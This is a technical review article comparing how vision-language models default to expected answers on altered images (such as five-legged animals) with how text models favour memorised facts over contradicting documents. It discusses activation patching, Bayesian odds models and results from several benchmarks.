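# Language priors over images and memory over documents: how far the two problems in AI models are alike

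## The two problems and a common way to describe them

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that accepts images as well as text. When a picture shows something unusual, a VLM sometimes reports the usual thing instead. Text-only language models have a similar fault: when given a document and a question, they sometimes answer from what they learned in training rather than from the document. Researchers mostly call the fault with pictures a "language prior" or "bias" and the fault with documents a "knowledge conflict". If the two faults have a common cause, a remedy that works on documents has a good chance of working on pictures too, but it may not if they only look alike.

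In the picture case, a model might be shown a photograph of a horse edited to have a fifth leg. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing or Knowing?*, print a similar example, in which a model is told to consider only the image, is asked how many legs there are, and answers "4". Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, used an image generator to add one leg to well-known animals, kept 68 five-legged mammals after checking the results by hand, and asked in neutral words how many legs "this animal" has. The five VLMs they tested made no mistakes on a set of unmodified pictures. This shows that the models recognise the subjects and know the usual number, but not that they count, since a model that never counts would also answer "four" for an ordinary horse. To separate bias from miscounting, Vo and colleagues also recorded how often the wrong answer was the usual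 number.

In the text case, suppose a model learned in training that a certain person heads a ministry. The prompt includes a recent article naming a successor and asks who heads the ministry now, but the model gives the old name. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) lists updated information as a common cause of such conflicts, and *Question Answering under Temporal Conflict* (2025) describes models relying on what they learned in training when a prompt contains conflicting evidence.

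### Context, memory and conflict

Context is whatever the model receives with the question, whether a document, a sentence or an image. Parametric knowledge, or "memory" for short, is what the model learned in training and holds in its weights. A context-memory conflict occurs when the context supports one answer (the context answer) and memory supports another (the prior answer). For the edited horse, the context answer is five and the prior answer is four.

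Context-memory conflict is easy to confuse with two other kinds of conflict: contradictions among several supplied passages and contradictions within the model's memory. *Task Matters* (2025) separates the three, following a classification by Xu and colleagues. Contradictions within memory can produce the ministry error even when the model is given no document. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) studies models that give an outdated fact by default even though the newer fact can be recovered from the same weights. An outdated answer is therefore not enough to show that a model ignored its context.

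A conflict also requires that the model has learned the relevant fact. If it never learned who designed a building, a false sentence about the architect contradicts nothing in its memory. Careful studies therefore exclude facts the model doesn't know. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick, 2026), for example, kept only items for which the model could identify the person or object and recall the fact when nothing contradicted it.

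The term "language prior" has a slightly wider meaning. *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding* (2025) defines it as a model's reliance on statistical patterns in text. Models also rely on these patterns with ordinary pictures, where doing so mostly helps. The reliance becomes visible when the image conflicts with the patterns, so many experiments use counterfactual images, which are made to contradict common knowledge. If the picture shows a normal horse, a model gives the same number of legs whether it looks or remembers. Below, "visual language prior" means the tendency to give the expected answer when the image shows something else.

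### How a vision-language model is built

Most VLMs have three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), roughly one for each patch of the picture. A projector, usually a small network, converts these vectors into the format the language model uses for words. The language backbone is a language model that learned mostly from text before its developers added images. It receives the converted vectors as extra tokens alongside the question's tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces the answer one token at a time. Some developers instead train on text and images together from the start, as Vo and colleagues note, but the models in this literature mostly have the three-part design.

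The main reason to suspect a common cause is that the same backbone stores the knowledge that horses have four legs, reads documents, and picks the final word of the answer, whether the evidence is a sentence or a picture. Li and colleagues suspect that VLMs rely on prior knowledge because the backbone's text training data is far larger than the set of image-caption pairs used to attach the encoder.

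Images, however, go through more steps than text before they reach the backbone. A sentence enters as tokens of the kind the backbone processed throughout training, while an image first passes through an encoder and a projector, which may lose detail. Li and colleagues therefore distinguish a perception failure, in which the visual evidence has degraded by the time the model forms an answer, from a utilization failure, in which the evidence is present in the backbone but the model does not use it reliably. The ministry error has no real counterpart to the perception failure. The two problems can share a mechanism only at the utilization stage, so it matters a good deal whether information about the fifth leg reached the backbone.

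In the backbone, each token position has a vector called the residual stream. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for each possible next token.

Attention heads are the units that copy information from some positions to others. One head might copy "five" from a sentence in the document to the position where the model produces the answer.

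MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on one position at a time, and researchers hold that they store much of a model's factual knowledge. In the account Paraselli and colleagues summarise, MLP layers at the position of a name add facts about the named entity to that position's vector, and attention heads at the end of the prompt then extract the fact needed to answer the question.

### Patching and ablation

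To find out which of these components produce an answer, researchers change something inside the model and watch the output. The main method is activation patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain with an example about landmarks in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. An experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal values. The experimenter then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", overwrites one value, such as the output of one MLP layer, with the saved value from the Louvre run, and checks whether probability moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this for each layer shows where the change of landmark affects the answer.

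Ablation is cruder. The experimenter replaces a component's output with zeros, or with its average over a dataset, and sees whether the behaviour survives.

Patching traces only the difference between the two prompts. Both landmark prompts are English sentences about a location, so the swap cannot reveal the components that handle English or locations. Li and colleagues give the model the same image and question twice, once with an instruction to rely on the image and once with an instruction to ignore it. Their patches can therefore show where the choice to use or ignore the image takes effect, but not where the model recognises a horse.

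The direction of the patch also matters. When a model gives the correct answer on a clean prompt but not on a corrupted one, copying clean values into the corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the answer. Copying corrupted values into the clean run tests whether the component is necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that these tests are not symmetric. If either of two heads can carry "five" to the end of the prompt, disabling one changes nothing, and a careless reader concludes that the head is irrelevant. Something similar happens in real models, where backup heads take over when the usual one is disabled. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, they made up for about 70% of the lost effect.

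*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) adds that the choice of metric and corruption method can lead to different conclusions about the same model. So if one team finds that document conflicts are settled at layer 15 and another finds that picture conflicts are settled at layer 22, their methods may explain some of the gap. The cleanest comparisons use the same procedure on the same model for both kinds of input.

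### Three situations that papers often merge

"Conflict" in a VLM can mean three rather different things.

The image in the horse example shows five legs, which contradicts the model's memory that horses have four. No text supports either number. This is the closest visual equivalent of a document that contradicts memory.

In other experiments the image only identifies someone or something, and a text contradicts what the model has learned about them. Paraselli and colleagues give the model a passage with a false fact about a celebrity, a building or an artwork, then ask about that fact, referring to the subject either by name or by picture. A photograph of a building does not contradict anything the model has learned about its architect, so the contradicting evidence is text in both versions. If the model gives the remembered architect more often with the photograph than with the name, the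 cause cannot be that it discounts what the picture shows. The two versions differ in how the model gets from the input to the entity, and therefore to the facts it has stored about it.

A third group of experiments pairs an image with a caption or passage in the prompt that contradicts it. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (Barua, Mahowald and Rudman, 2026) illustrates this with a photograph of a clear blue sky and a passage that describes the sky as overcast and gray. This conflict need not involve memory, because skies can be either color and nothing in the model's weights determines the color of this one. A model that answers according to the passage has followed one piece of context over another.

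In *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) classify conflicts in nearly the same way, with three sources (vision, text and prior knowledge) and one type of conflict for each pair. They have no separate category for the case where a photograph merely identifies a building, which counts as a conflict between text and prior knowledge. They also distinguish conflicts that exist in the input from those that become active while the model reasons, and not every conflict in the input becomes active.

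*Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) points out that several recent studies with images as context do not explicitly control for conflicts with parametric memory. Such a study can show that a model favours text over pictures, but not that it favours memory over pictures. Because "language prior" is a tempting label for both preferences, readers who compare studies may confuse them.

### The description in odds

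There is a simple way to put the horse and the ministry on one scale. Write the model's leaning before it sees any evidence as odds, and multiply by the strength of the evidence:

$$\frac{P(\text{five}\mid\text{evidence})}{P(\text{four}\mid\text{evidence})}=\frac{P(\text{five})}{P(\text{four})}\times\frac{P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{five})}{P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{four})}$$

This is Bayes' rule. The left side is the posterior odds, the first factor on the right is the prior odds, and the last factor (the Bayes factor) is how much more probable the evidence is if the answer is five than if it is four.

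Suppose that memory gives prior odds of 99 to 1 for four legs. The edited picture is fairly clear, and the model extracts evidence of 20 to 1 for five. The odds for four fall to about 5 to 1 (99 divided by 20), so "four" is still the answer, with a probability of about 83%. If the model instead reads the sentence "This horse has five legs", and that evidence has a strength of 500 to 1, the odds become about 5 to 1 for five, and "five" gets about 83%. These numbers are invented, but they show that the strength of the evidence alone can change the answer.

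| Prior odds for four | Evidence for five | Resulting answer |
|---|---|---|
| 99 to 1 | clear picture, 20 to 1 | "four", about 83% |
| 99 to 1 | sentence, 500 to 1 | "five", about 83% |
| 99 to 1 | blurred picture, 2 to 1 | "four", about 98% |
| 9 to 1 (a less familiar animal) | clear picture, 20 to 1 | "five", about 69% |

Researchers have applied this description to both problems. For text models, *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) treats examples in the prompt as accumulating evidence and steering as a change in the prior odds. Steering shifts the model's residual stream along a chosen direction. On settings left out of the fit, predictions from the paper's fitted formula had a correlation of 0.98 with the probabilities that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters gave to its answers. But the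 tasks concerned personas such as narcissism, so applying the result to facts in documents is an analogy.

For VLMs, Barua and colleagues work with logarithms, so that multiplication turns into addition, and they allow each source its own weight:

$$s_J=\pi_0+\beta_T e_T+\beta_V e_V$$

Here $s_J$ is the log-odds between the passage's answer and the picture's answer when both are present, $\pi_0$ is the log-odds from the question alone, $e_T$ and $e_V$ are the evidence from text and image, and the two $\beta$s are the weights. A weight of one means that a source counts for as much in combination as it does alone. If a model extracts 20 to 1 from the horse picture but gives visual evidence a weight of one half, the effective strength is the square root of 20, about 4.5 to 1, and the probability of "four" is about 96%. A second model that perceives the picture less well, extracting only 4.5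 to 1, but applies full weight gives the same 96%, so the answer alone is not enough to distinguish a perception problem from a weighting problem.

Barua and colleagues could separate the two because they measured each source alone. On undamaged inputs, the passages supplied 1.4 to 3.8 times as much evidence as the pictures (on the log scale), which is unsurprising when a passage spells the answer out and a picture needs interpreting. Two of the four models gave visual evidence more weight than text on every dataset, yet one of them, Qwen3.5-4B, still favoured the passage on one set of photographs. Summarising that result as "VLMs trust text over images" would misstate how the model weighted the two sources, even though it fits the outcome.

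When memory is weighed against a single picture, the formula can be true by construction. Researchers usually measure the evidence in a picture by asking the question with and without it and taking the difference in log-odds. (Contrastive decoding, a family of remedies, builds on a similar comparison.) Adding that difference back to the prior always gives the model's log-odds with the picture, whatever the model did, so the formula is testable only when measurements from one setting are used to predict another. Barua and colleagues did this for pictures against passages. They fitted the weights where at most one source was degraded, by blurring the image or replacing words in the passage, and predicted answers where both were. The fit explained 80 to 86% of the variance for three models and 69% for the fourth. They did not vary the prior independently of the evidence, and they leave conflicts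 with parametric knowledge to future work. One of their results suggests the formula may not hold for such conflicts. When they also fitted a weight for the prior, Qwen3.5's was 0.53 to 0.66, whereas Bayes' rule requires 1.

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports an experiment closer to the horse example. The experimenters recoloured objects in photographs (a purple banana, say), faded the colour in steps, and compared questions about "the banana" with questions about "the object". In five of six models, naming the banana pulled answers away from the visible colour more strongly as that colour faded, relative to the unnamed question. The odds description predicts an effect in this direction. But the exact formula still lacks a good test for conflicts between memory and pictures, because a Bayesian prediction built from each model's own prior and likelihood failed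 a calibration check and the experimenters did not use it.

### What similar answers can establish

The odds formula describes a model's answers and does not imply that the model stores the prior as a number and multiplies it. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) accepts that trained sequence models can approximate Bayesian predictions in controlled tasks, but adds that this does not show that arbitrary natural-language prompts trigger Bayesian inference.

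A model that blends two cues on every trial can have the same average answer as one that switches between them. In another experiment in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, VLMs estimated a marker's position from an image and a sentence that gave a range. Their average answers looked like a weighted blend of the two cues, but between 39% and 78% of individual answers copied the exact midpoint of the stated range. A weight of 0.3 on the image therefore often meant that the model copied the text on most trials and read the image on the rest.

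Any system that weighs evidence against expectation will sometimes keep the expected answer when a picture or document contradicts it, and will do so more often when the expectation is strong or the evidence is weak. People do this, and so would two programs with no code in common. A VLM could settle picture conflicts in one set of layers and document conflicts in another, and both could follow the formula. So if a model sticks to familiar facts in both kinds of test, that is very weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

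Different answers are also poor evidence against a shared mechanism. In the worked example, the picture and the sentence were combined with the same prior under the same rule, but the answers were opposite because one piece of evidence was 25 times as strong as the other. If a model follows sentences and neglects pictures, a similar difference in strength may be the whole explanation. To test for a shared mechanism, an experimenter has to match the strength of the evidence across the two forms, or examine the model's internals to see whether a component that settles conflicts between documents and memory also settles conflicts between pictures and the language prior.

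### When memory is the better guide

In the experiments so far, the prior answer has been wrong by design, but outside the laboratory it is often right. If a reader has prior odds of 99 to 1 for a fact and meets a contradicting sentence from a source that deserves only 9 to 1, the odds still favor the remembered fact by 11 to 1, and giving it up would be a mistake. Similarly, if the image of the horse is so blurred that the legs merge, "four" is the sensible guess. *Task Matters* warns that blindly following the context can be particularly harmful when models evaluate other models' output.

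The correct answer also depends on what the prompt asks for. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) discusses a sentence that names David Nutter as the director of a film that the model attributes to Gus Trikonis. "Nutter" is correct if the model is told to answer from the document, and "Trikonis" if it is told to answer from its own knowledge. Some questions about pictures have the same ambiguity. "How many legs does this animal have?" is about the picture, but the answer to "How many legs does a horse have?" is four whatever the picture shows, unless the prompt says to go by the image alone.

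Models also fail in the other direction, by following the context when told to ignore it. When Li and colleagues show a VLM a watermelon with a red rind and tell it to ignore the image and name the main colour of the outer shell, it answers "Red". They therefore test each item twice, once with an instruction to use the context and once with an instruction to ignore it. Pair accuracy is the share of items for which the model gives the context answer the first time and the prior answer the second. A model that always copies the picture or always answers from memory scores zero.

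## Tests with documents and images that contradict memory

In the simplest experiments on both problems, researchers choose a fact that a model has learned, give the model a document or picture that contradicts it, and record only which answer the model gives. The document tests went through several designs as later teams found faults in the early ones, and some of the same faults appear in the picture tests.

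### Swapping the answer in a passage

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took questions paired with passages containing the answer, and used software to replace every mention of the answer with another entity of the same type. One passage said that the United States declared war on Germany in 1917, and the altered version said that it declared war on Taiwan. When they asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered "Germany".

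The model was T5, an older text model. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned it (trained it further on one task) to answer questions from a passage, using either questions from web searches or questions about news articles. They kept only the questions that the model answered correctly with the original passage, and summarised its answers to the altered passages in a memorisation ratio:

$$M_R=\frac{p_o}{p_o+p_s}$$

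Here $p_o$ is the share of altered passages for which the model gives the original answer, and $p_s$ is the share for which it gives the substitute. Suppose that, on 100 altered passages, the model gives the original answer 20 times, the substitute 50 times and some other answer 30 times. The ratio is then 20/70, or about 29%, because it excludes the 30 other answers.

Models trained on the search questions rarely gave the substitute answer more than half the time, and they gave the original answer in up to 20% of cases. Models trained on the news questions gave the original answer in up to 75% of cases.

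Much of the memory behind these numbers came from the fine-tuning. For the search-question model, the memorisation ratio was 29.5% on questions from its own training set, 27.1% on new questions whose answers had occurred in the training set, and 1.5% on new questions with unfamiliar answers. It may be that the model follows a passage unless it was recently trained to give the old answer, or that the unfamiliar answers were never in its memory to compete with the passage. The ratio cannot distinguish between these explanations, as *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out for questions with low ratios. Keeping only the questions that the model answered correctly doesn't help, since it could have copied the answers from the original passages.

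T5's neglect of the document was largely a product of its training data. During fine-tuning, a search system supplied the passages, and some lacked the answer. The more often the answer was missing, the higher the memorisation ratio, which makes sense because a model that keeps receiving useless passages does better by learning the answers. When Longpre and colleagues added passages with swapped answers to the training set, the ratio on training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%. The neglect also grew with model size. On familiar questions, the ratio rose from under 15% in the smallest T5 (60 million parameters) to at least 50% in the largest (11 billion).

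Some of the errors came from the editing itself. In one variant, Longpre and colleagues replaced the answer with another name for the same thing, such as "Simon Peter" for "Saint Peter". Nothing in the passage contradicted the model's memory, but at least 15% of its answers were neither of the two names. Human readers also picked out the intended answer less often in the ordinary swapped passages (82%) than in the originals (91%).

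The experimenters deliberately made some swaps absurd by replacing a date or a number with a name. After these swaps, the model kept its original answer at least 83% of the time on questions close to its training set. A careful human reader might do the same, so a high memorisation ratio isn't always a fault.

### Passages that fit the new answer

Swapping only a name in a passage leaves the rest supporting the old answer. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2024) describes how Xie and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this by having a language model write whole passages supporting a false answer. One passage gives Néma, a town in Mauritania, as the capital of the Kingdom of France, and adds a royal palace and a government website as confirmation. Models gave up the remembered answer more often when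 the passage contradicting it looked realistic.

However, when Xie and colleagues supplied both a passage that agreed with memory and one that contradicted it, models often gave the answer from the passage that agreed. The odds formula predicts this without a separate bias, because two equally strong passages that point in opposite directions cancel out, and the answer then depends on the prior odds.

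Several passages that agree with each other have the opposite effect. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) applied the name-swapping test to a model that reads several retrieved passages together. The memorisation ratio was low when the search system was good at finding passages with the answer. Some reliance on memory (2 to 15%) remained even after the experimenters altered every passage.

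Kortukov and colleagues went further and used real documents instead of invented ones. They first asked each model questions with no document and kept the ones it got wrong. One model, for example, answered that Nikola Tesla caught malaria in 1873. A second program then removed any answer that the document didn't contradict. Finally, they gave the model the real document, in which Tesla catches cholera, and asked again.

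The models rarely kept their wrong answers. Across six sets of questions, Llama2-7B kept its wrong answer in 1.6% of cases on average, switched to the correct one in 77.0%, and switched to a different wrong answer in 21.3%. The highest rate of keeping the wrong answer was 6.2%, for Mixtral-8x7B on trivia questions. Kortukov and colleagues conclude that models ignoring retrieved documents "is not a significant practical problem".

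These results differ sharply from the 20% and 75% of the earlier test, but the tests differed in more than the realism of their documents. Kortukov and colleagues tested chat models that had never gone through T5's training on poor search results. They also note that Si and colleagues (2023), who ran the name-swapping test on GPT-3 models, got the original answer from them less often than Longpre and colleagues had from theirs.

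The facts differed as well. Kortukov and colleagues kept only wrong answers, which probably selected questions on which the models had weak beliefs. A model that answers "malaria" may be guessing, and might have answered "typhoid" to a slightly different prompt. In the odds description, such a guess has low prior odds, so modest evidence overturns it. The result is encouraging for products that use documents to correct a model's mistakes, but it is much weaker evidence about facts that a model has learned well, such as the number of legs on a horse.

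### The model's own wrong answer in the document

Kortukov and colleagues examined the few cases in which a model kept its wrong answer. In one, the question was who headlined a Super Bowl halftime show. The model's wrong answer from memory was "Beyoncé", and the document named her as a guest and Coldplay as the headline act. Depending on the set of questions, the document contained Llama2-7B's wrong answer in 32 to 88% of the cases in which the model kept that answer, compared with 5 to 28% of all conflicts.

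This is only a correlation, so they also edited the documents. First they removed the beginning of the model's wrong answer wherever it appeared. On the web search questions, Llama2-7B then kept its answer in 0.7% of cases instead of 1.4%, but its accuracy didn't improve (79.3% against 79.6%). In some of the cases where it stopped keeping its answer, it evidently gave a different wrong one, which suggests that it had trouble reading these documents anyway.

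Kortukov and colleagues then did the reverse and added the wrong answer after the document, labelled "Unrelated text". The share of kept answers rose from 1.4% to 12.5% on the search questions, and from 0.4% to 12.0% on questions about Wikipedia passages. This is a large effect for text that a human reader would skip. However, the main experiment added only the model's own answer. A model might sometimes repeat any plausible name placed just before the question, so part of the rise may have nothing to do with memory. They also tried larger models, which may reduce the effect but don't remove it.

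Like the Super Bowl article, an edited picture nearly always contains plenty of support for the prior answer. If someone adds a fifth leg to a picture of a horse, the four usual legs and the rest of the horse are still there.

### The same contradiction in different tasks

All of these experiments assume that the model should follow the document. *Task Matters* drops this assumption and puts the same contradiction into tasks that call for different sources. Its questions come from two datasets in which each question has at least two defensible answers. The experimenters asked each model every question in several wordings and recorded an answer as the model's belief only if the model gave it every time and rejected the alternative.

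They then paired each question with three kinds of passage. If a model attributed the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to a boulder from an asteroid impact, one passage gave the same cause, another gave a plausible alternative such as the gravity of Mars, and a third gave an implausible one, a dance party. They tested six models, the newest of which was GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

Passages that contradicted the models' memory made little difference when the task was to copy the relevant sentence, but they made all six models do worse when the task was to answer from the passage alone. GPT-5.2 had the largest drop, scoring about 31 percentage points lower with implausible passages than with passages that agreed with its memory.

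Another task told the model to answer from its own knowledge instead. GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with that knowledge, 71.8% when the passage was implausible and 33.7% when it was a plausible contradiction. So GPT-5.2 relied too much on memory in the previous task and too much on the passage in this one. A single score for how strongly it prefers memory would average these opposite errors and could come out close to normal.

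In the task that called for using the passage, models also followed a contradicting passage more often when the experimenters repeated it several times. The gain was about as large as from adding an explanation. A repeated sentence supplies no new evidence, so an ideal Bayesian reader would not change its beliefs. Length and repetition can therefore change the result of a conflict test even when the facts stay the same.

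Many researchers use a language model to grade free-text answers, but *Task Matters* warns that the grader's own memory can affect the scores. In one example, the question was whether toothache can be treated at home, and the reference answer was "Yes". The tested model had followed a passage that recommended sandpaper and motor oil. GPT-4o marked the response as wrong because the advice was dangerous, although it was only supposed to compare the response with the reference. On 50 responses, agreement between GPT-4o and a human grader was 0.79, compared with 0.90 between two humans (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement). The experimenters therefore used multiple-choice questions for most of their tasks.

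### Altered animals, logos and patterns

The largest set of picture results comes from Vo and colleagues, whose five-legged mammals were one part of a wider test. They altered seven kinds of picture, made each in three sizes, and put two neutral counting questions to five VLMs of 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. (The optical illusions came with a yes-or-no question instead.)

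| Subject | Alteration | Images | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | one extra leg | 273 | 2.1% |
| Car and shoe logos | a different number of stripes, circles, points or curves | 207 | 6.1% |
| National flags | one star or stripe more or fewer | 120 | 9.3% |
| Chess and xiangqi pieces | one piece missing or replaced | 144 | 26.3% |
| Game boards | one row or column more or fewer | 84 | 2.3% |
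| Optical illusions | half original, half with the opposite correct answer | 396 | 50.9% |
| Patterned grids | one cell that breaks the pattern | 168 | 22.4% |

Average accuracy over the seven subjects was 17.05%, and the models gave the expected answer 75.7% of the time. Without the illusions, average accuracy falls to 11.4%, because the illusions use yes-or-no questions and a model that guesses gets half of them right. The models answered 78% of the original illusions correctly but only 24% of the altered ones.

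The patterned grids need a different explanation from the rest, because Vo and colleagues invented the patterns and no model can have learned them in training. The expected answer comes from the neighbouring cells, and 56% of the models' wrong answers matched the grid's pattern. A picture can thus create an expectation by itself, and a model may follow that expectation over a detail even when it has no memory of the pattern.

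Accuracy also depended on how visible the alteration was. The models scored 17.6% on shoe logos but only 0.4% on car logos, and Vo and colleagues suggest that this is because the badge takes up too little of a photograph of a whole car. The odds description predicts this result for weak evidence, but a model with no bias would also do worse on car logos if it were poor at detecting small details.

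The overall result was similar for two later models. Grok-4 averaged 17.7%. GPT-5 reached 30.7%, mostly because it counted chess pieces well (84.7%), but it got only 4.8% of the animals right.

#### Prompts, names and backgrounds

Telling the models not to assume anything from prior knowledge and to answer only from the image raised average accuracy by 1.9 points, and asking them to check their answer raised it by 2.7. Writing the subject's name above the picture ("Adidas", for example) lowered accuracy by 4.5 points. All three changes are small, but their directions are what one would expect if recognising the subject encourages the usual answer.

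Removing the background did much more, raising average accuracy from 17.1% to 38.1% and reducing the share of expected answers from 75.7% to 35.1%. Vo and colleagues conclude that the background leads models to the biased answer, which is plausible because an animal is harder to recognise without its surroundings. But removing the background also makes the relevant detail easier to find, so it may have both weakened the prior and strengthened the evidence. Accuracy rose only about half as much as the share of expected answers fell, so models must often have replaced the usual number with another wrong answer.

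For models without image tools, accuracy first rose with the length of the reasoning, to about 40% on part of the questions, and then fell. Tools for cropping and zooming helped o4-mini more clearly. It answered 51.6% of questions correctly when it used them, but it used them on only 30% of questions. Since o4-mini chose when to use the tools, those questions may have been easier to begin with. Even with the tools, it was right only 8.3% of the time on animals.

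### Staged questions

A model can give a wrong answer about an altered picture for several reasons. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) tried to separate them in *VLind-Bench* by asking four questions in a fixed order. One of their pictures shows the Statue of Liberty holding a sword instead of a torch.

1. The model sees an ordinary picture of the statue and judges, by common sense, whether the statue holds a torch and whether it holds a sword.
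2. It sees the altered picture and judges whether the Statue of Liberty is in it and whether an umbrella is.
3. It sees the altered picture together with a sentence stating that the statue holds a sword. The prompt tells it to forget common sense, and it judges the torch and the sword again.
4. It does the same without the sentence.

At every stage the model must accept the true statement and reject the false one, so a model that always answers "true" scores zero. The final score covers only the items on which the model passed the first three stages. Failures at the fourth stage are supposed to come from the language prior, because the model has already shown that it can identify the usual fact, recognise the subject and give answers that contradict common sense.

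The filter changes the results considerably. Over all items, LLaVA-1.5 13B and InstructBLIP 7B answered the fourth question correctly about equally often, 20.9% and 21.0% of the time. On the items that passed the earlier stages, LLaVA scored 42.0% and InstructBLIP only 14.6%. Without the first three questions, the two models would have seemed equally biased.

GPT-4o did best, with 89.8%. The best open model, OmniLMM 12B, reached 81.4% after training in which people had corrected answers that didn't match the image. Within each of the two main families of open models, the smallest version scored lowest. On Vo and colleagues' pictures, however, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL gave the expected answer more often than the 7-billion-parameter version (67.9% against 52.6%).

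The third question is close to a document test inside a VLM, because a sentence in the prompt contradicts common knowledge. LLaVA-NEXT 72B answered it correctly on 75.5% of all items, but scored 46.7% on the fourth question, which omits the sentence. So it failed on about a quarter of the items even when a sentence stated the answer, and on a further 29% (or somewhat more) when only the picture showed it. GPT-4o scored 97.0% and 89.4%. These gaps aren't a fair comparison of text with images, because the altered picture was present for both questions and the sentence was added to it.

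The second question is the weak point because it checks whether the model recognises the statue, but the later answer depends on the sword. A model that sees the statue clearly and mistakes the sword for a torch passes the first three stages and fails the fourth, and Lee and colleagues then count this perception failure as a language prior. Their results for different topics suggest this flaw matters. On items about weight, which a picture can show only indirectly, OmniLMM scored zero and GPT-4o scored 61.0%, although GPT-4o scored above 90% on most other topics.

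GPT-4o scores almost 90% here, while the newer GPT-4.1 averages 13.9% on the pictures of Vo and colleagues. The difference probably has more to do with how the pictures were altered than with the form of the question. A sword is a separate object with its own shape, whereas a fifth leg looks like the other four, and a model can only notice it by counting. The form of the question may also contribute, since the statements in VLind-Bench name the sword and so tell the model what to look for. But Vo and colleagues also asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether a five-legged puma is "an animal with 4 legs", and their models were right on only 25.1% of the altered pictures, compared with all of the originals.

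### How the tests check knowledge and reading

To attribute an error to memory, an experimenter has to show that the model had learned the prior answer and could read the evidence against it. The five tests differ on both points.

| Test | Check that the model knows the prior answer | Check that it can read the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | correct answer with the original passage | the same correct answer, and human readers |
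| Kortukov and colleagues | one answer without a document | no separate check, but every document contains the answer |
| *Task Matters* | same answer in several wordings, and rejection of the rival answer | copying the right sentence from the same passage |
| Vo and colleagues | correct name and count for ordinary pictures | human viewers, and other models that count well |
| Lee and colleagues | correct judgements about the usual fact | recognition of the main object |

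Checking what a model knows is easiest when the prior answer is common knowledge. Few people would doubt that GPT-4.1 knows how many legs a dog has, and Vo and colleagues needed only 66 ordinary pictures to confirm that their models knew this kind of fact. The text tests use more obscure facts, so a single answer is weaker evidence of what the model had stored. *Task Matters* has the strictest check, although it acknowledges that models tend to agree with whatever a question suggests and that asking in several wordings only reduces this problem.

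It is easier to check whether a model has read the evidence when the evidence is text than when it is an image. An experimenter can ask the model to copy out the sentence that answers the question. The words are already in the prompt, so the model can reproduce them without judging whether they are true. *Task Matters* repeated its analysis on items where the model had copied correctly, and the effect of contradiction remained, so on those items the model could find the evidence but still did not follow it.

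Because a picture contains no answer to copy, the only direct way to check whether a model can see five legs is to ask how many there are, which is the test question itself. If the model answers "four", it may have failed to see the fifth leg, or it may have seen it and still answered from memory. Experimenters therefore use indirect checks, but none of them fully separates these two explanations.

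Lee and colleagues ask about another part of the picture, which avoids the prior but doesn't test whether the model sees the detail that matters. Showing the picture to people or to another model establishes only that the detail is visible. People count the legs in these pictures almost perfectly after two seconds. Moondream, a small model with 2 billion parameters, marks the position of each leg and counts the marks, and it got 74.4% of the animals right. The extra legs are therefore not too faint for every VLM, but GPT-4.1 has a different vision encoder, which may pass on less detail.

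The experimenter can also keep the count the same and change the object, for instance by showing five rectangles, because no model has learned how many rectangles to expect. But rectangles are also easier to tell apart than legs, so a model that counts them correctly might still miss a leg that is behind another.

### Why memory wins

Answer tests can measure how often a model answers from memory when a document or image contradicts it, but the rate depends on the chosen items as much as on the model. Llama2-7B kept 1.6% of its wrong answers when real documents corrected them, while the VLMs tested by Vo and colleagues gave the usual number in 94% of their errors on animals. These two figures therefore don't show how strong a single tendency is in text and in images.

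They also don't show why a model fails. A VLM that answers "four" for the five-legged horse may have failed to perceive the extra leg, or perceived it but failed to use that information, or recognised a horse and never counted the legs. Weakening the prior would help only if evidence for five legs had reached the backbone.

One of the prompting experiments by Vo and colleagues partly separates these cases. They showed o4-mini and GPT-4.1 one normal and one altered animal with correct labels, described the labels as verified, and added a hint that the animal they were asking about had an unusual number of legs. The hint should remove most of the reason to answer "four". With it, o4-mini's rate of expected answers on animals fell from 97.3% to 13.0%, but its accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 8.3%, because it now mostly gave other wrong numbers. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.5% to 60.8%, so expectation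 seems to have caused a large part of its errors. In o4-mini, expectation had hidden a second problem with reading the number of legs, since a model that can read the number has little reason to get it wrong once it knows that the usual number doesn't apply.

Vo and colleagues trained a linear probe on a small open VLM, LLaVA-OneVision with a backbone of half a billion parameters. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a fact from a model's internal values, in this case whether a mammal has four legs or five. The probe was right 95.3% of the time from the output of the vision encoder, 91.2% after the projector, and 89.1% in the last layer of the backbone. The VLM itself answered "4" for 99.4% of the five-legged animals.

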